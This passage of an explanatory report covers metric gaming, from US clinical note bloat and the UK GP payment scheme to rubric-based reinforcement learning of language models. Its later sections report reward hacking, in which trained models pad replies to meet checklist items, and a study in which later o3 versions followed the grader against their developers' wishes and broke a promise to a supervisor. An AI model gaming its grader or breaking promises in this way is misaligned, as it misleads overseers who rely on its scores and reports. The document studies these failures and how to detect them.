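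Electronic records made such elements easy to add. In a study of more than 26,000 notes that the neurology article cites, doctors had typed only 18 per cent of the text. Another 46 per cent was copied, and 35 per cent was imported from other parts of the record. One surgeon in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* describes building note templates by going through the payment requirements and trying to "hit them all". The skin examination counted only if the template listed it separately.

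The payment rules are probably not the only cause. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* says there is little evidence on why notes grew longer, and that other regulations changed as electronic records spread. Still, by 2017 CMS described its own documentation guidelines as potentially outdated.

### When Britain stopped paying for recorded care

British general practice offers better evidence, because the health service stopped paying for some recorded actions and kept paying for others. The Quality and Outcomes Framework began in 2004 with more than 150 indicators of good care, which together made up 20 to 25 per cent of a practice's income. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) followed 12 indicators that lost their payments in 2014 and six that kept them. It used 2010 to 2017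 records from 2,819 English practices and compared each indicator with its earlier trend. All 12 fell in the first year after payments stopped, while the other six changed little.

| Indicator that lost its payment | How it reaches the record | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle advice for people with high blood pressure | Somebody writes it down | 62.3 |
| Thyroid test for people with an underactive thyroid | The laboratory result updates the record | 12.1 |
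| Controlled cholesterol in people with heart disease | The laboratory result updates the record | 10.7 |

The thyroid figure is the best evidence that patients lost care, because a missing result almost certainly means nobody did the test. The cholesterol figure is harder to interpret because the scheme counted an unrecorded result as a missed target, so the fall could reflect fewer people being tested rather than higher cholesterol.

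For lifestyle advice, the study cannot separate lost recording from lost care, because nobody observed the consultations. If doctors cut back on advice as much as on thyroid tests, about 12 of the 62 points are lost care and 50 are lost recording. But advice takes time in a consultation, so it may have fallen further. Some earlier entries may also have recorded advice that doctors barely gave, in which case the record became more accurate when the payment stopped. Minchin and colleagues conclude only that part of the overall decline was probably a change in documentation and that the laboratory measures suggest care changed too. Pulse, a magazine for general practitioners, lists advice to stop smoking among the indicators that kept their payments, so recorded advice held up where practices still earned money for it.

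Payment may also have improved care. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme. A year after a payment began, the typical indicator was 6.1 percentage points above its previous trend. After three years the gain had shrunk to 0.7 points, partly because some indicators were already near their maximum. Three years after a payment ended, the typical indicator was 12.8 points below trend. Part of the evidence on ending payments comes from *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023), which compared Scotland, which dropped the scheme in 2016, with England, which kept it.

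The strongest sign of a real benefit is in hospital admissions, which the practices could not change by editing their notes. By the scheme's third year, preventable admissions for conditions it covered had fallen by 7.7 per cent relative to those for other conditions. Other policies may have contributed, and deaths from the covered conditions did not fall faster than in comparable countries. There is also evidence of gaming, because blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were lower than readings at other times of the year and tended to be right at the target.

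### Why training rewards what the grader can see

Developers can use a rubric score to train a model as well as to evaluate it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to each request, a grader scores them, and training makes replies like the high scorers more likely. The method in most of the experiments below compares each reply with the others in its group. If reply $i$ scores $R_i$, and the group's scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the reply's advantage is

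$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The grader's score depends only on the text, so a change that raises the score earns the same reward whether or not it helps the user.

A criterion that every reply in the group misses lowers all the scores equally, so it has no effect on the advantage. Suppose the asthma assistant asks why the person isn't using their inhaler in only 1 per cent of its replies. If each group has eight replies to the same request, about 92 per cent of groups will contain no reply that asks this. In those groups, the points for asking don't affect training, which can only encourage replies that meet easier criteria, such as explaining inhaler technique.

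Making the question mandatory works well in evaluation but would not help here, because all eight replies would score zero and training would have no difference between them to learn from. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that when rewards were this sparse, only about 6.5 per cent of groups gave the model a useful signal.

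### Experiments in which the scores parted

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical requests, using a rubric that added up points. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, which resemble the training rubric. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which test whether the reply gets the decision right for the user. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

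A version whose replies were 42 per cent shorter still scored only 27.1 on the physicians' criteria, so length was not the main problem. Grouping the training criteria without rewording them, and counting a group only if the reply met every criterion in it, raised the score to 34.9 and recovered about a third of the loss.

Gaps in a rubric probably matter too. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that about 90 per cent of the weight in their rubrics rewarded a reply for including something, and under 9 per cent rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. They trained a model on medical questions with a fairly accurate grader, then had three leading models compare its replies with the original model's. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of requests when they used the rubric, but preferred the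 original on 78.4 per cent when they did not. The trained model's replies were more complete, but also longer and with more false claims.

Training with a weak grader led to more undeserved credit. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked the criteria that it newly marked as satisfied during training. All three judges rejected 39 per cent of these early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With the better grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The weak grader often gave credit when a reply met only half of a two-part criterion, or only implied what the criterion required.

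Training a model to raise a score can start to do damage late in training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scored a model every 20 training steps with both the training grader and a stronger judge. On hard medical questions, the two scores rose together at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent and began to fall, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72 per cent. A developer who watched only the training grader's score would have had no reason to stop training.

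### Experiments in which both improved

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using rubrics that another model had extracted from published papers. Rubric scores rose. Human experts in machine learning spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's for 70 per cent of research goals. The plans had grown much longer in early experiments, so the researchers set a strict length limit. They also had the grader check the part of the plan that addressed each criterion for general faults, such as vagueness or an overlooked flaw.

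*Expert-Guided Rubrics* also found gains of about one point in 100 with two judges that never saw the rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the method that harmed medical replies improved creative and other writing. The type of task may explain some of these differences. A research plan that covers more of the requirements is usually better, but medical advice can depend on one decision that extra material obscures.

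Only Goel's study used human experts to judge the results. The others relied on judge models, and none of them followed up with users. The trained models were also small, so the size of the effect in the leading models of late 2026 is unknown.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

Training might also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even against its developers' wishes. Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this by changing what models believed about the grader.

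Researchers took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. For some copies, the documents said that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. For others, the preferences were reversed. The difference in how often the two sets of copies used single quotation marks shows whose preference the model follows.

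Later versions sided more with the grader, on average, across three such features of style and 14 coding tests. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less from version to version.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it then could not finish its task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

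| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator who saw only its behaviour then would have thought it trustworthy.

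The evidence comes from a single run of one model family and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. Training on invented documents may also have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader. The result therefore doesn't establish whether an assistant trained on conversation rubrics would behave this way, or how common the tendency is in released models, which go through safety training.

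### Signs that the score has become the target

Suppose a developer trains the asthma assistant on the 20-point rubric, with the points simply added up. These results are invented.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average rubric score | 60% | 75% |
| Average length of reply | 180 words | 540 words |
| Replies containing "use your inhaler every day" | 35% | 98% |
| Replies that ask why the inhaler isn't helping | 1% | 1% |
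| Decisions that reviewers judge suitable | 30% | 29% |
| Users taking the inhaler daily after two weeks | 50% | 51% |

The rubric score has gone up because the assistant now adds the easy items to nearly every reply. The clearest warning is that reviewers see no improvement. The outcome hasn't changed either, which supports the reviewers' judgment but would be weak evidence alone, because outcome studies are often too small to detect a modest benefit. For an agent, the equivalent warning is that the judge's score rises while the share of tasks that end in the correct state stays the same.

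Longer replies and stock phrases are less conclusive, since a useful warning may belong in every reply, but they are easy to count and can show where to look. In Yang's study, late replies consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late reply to a science question reached the length limit. Evaluators should also look at each part of the score. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some parts fell steadily while the total rose.

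### Keeping the score useful

A developer can look for weaknesses in a rubric before training by editing some replies and scoring them again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an item from the checklist, without saying anything useful about it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A rubric that produces scores like these needs to be fixed before anyone trains on it.

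Changing the criteria during training makes shortcuts less effective. Yang and colleagues removed a random part of each rubric at every step, scoring all replies to the same request on the same remaining criteria so that they stayed comparable. With about half of the criteria removed, the average score from the stronger judge late in training was 57.4 per cent on science questions, against 50.4 per cent with the full rubric. In medicine the gain was only about two points. The method slowed the fall in scores from their peak but did not prevent it, and removing 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) instead added new criteria during training, drawn from differences between pairs of replies, and improved results on rubrics written by people.

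Some measures should stay out of training altogether. Paired cases with a hidden fact, reviewers' verdicts and checks of the end state are all suitable. In medicine, Ho and colleagues similarly prefer to evaluate a payment scheme with independent measurements rather than with the data that practices report to get paid. Using a judge model from another family takes less work, but it may miss the same errors as the training grader.

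Even a measure kept out of training becomes a target if developers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions are equally good, each making a suitable decision half the time, and reviewers read 100 conversations from each. The highest score will be about 59 per cent by luck. Before relying on that figure, the developer should have reviewers judge a new random sample of the chosen version's conversations.
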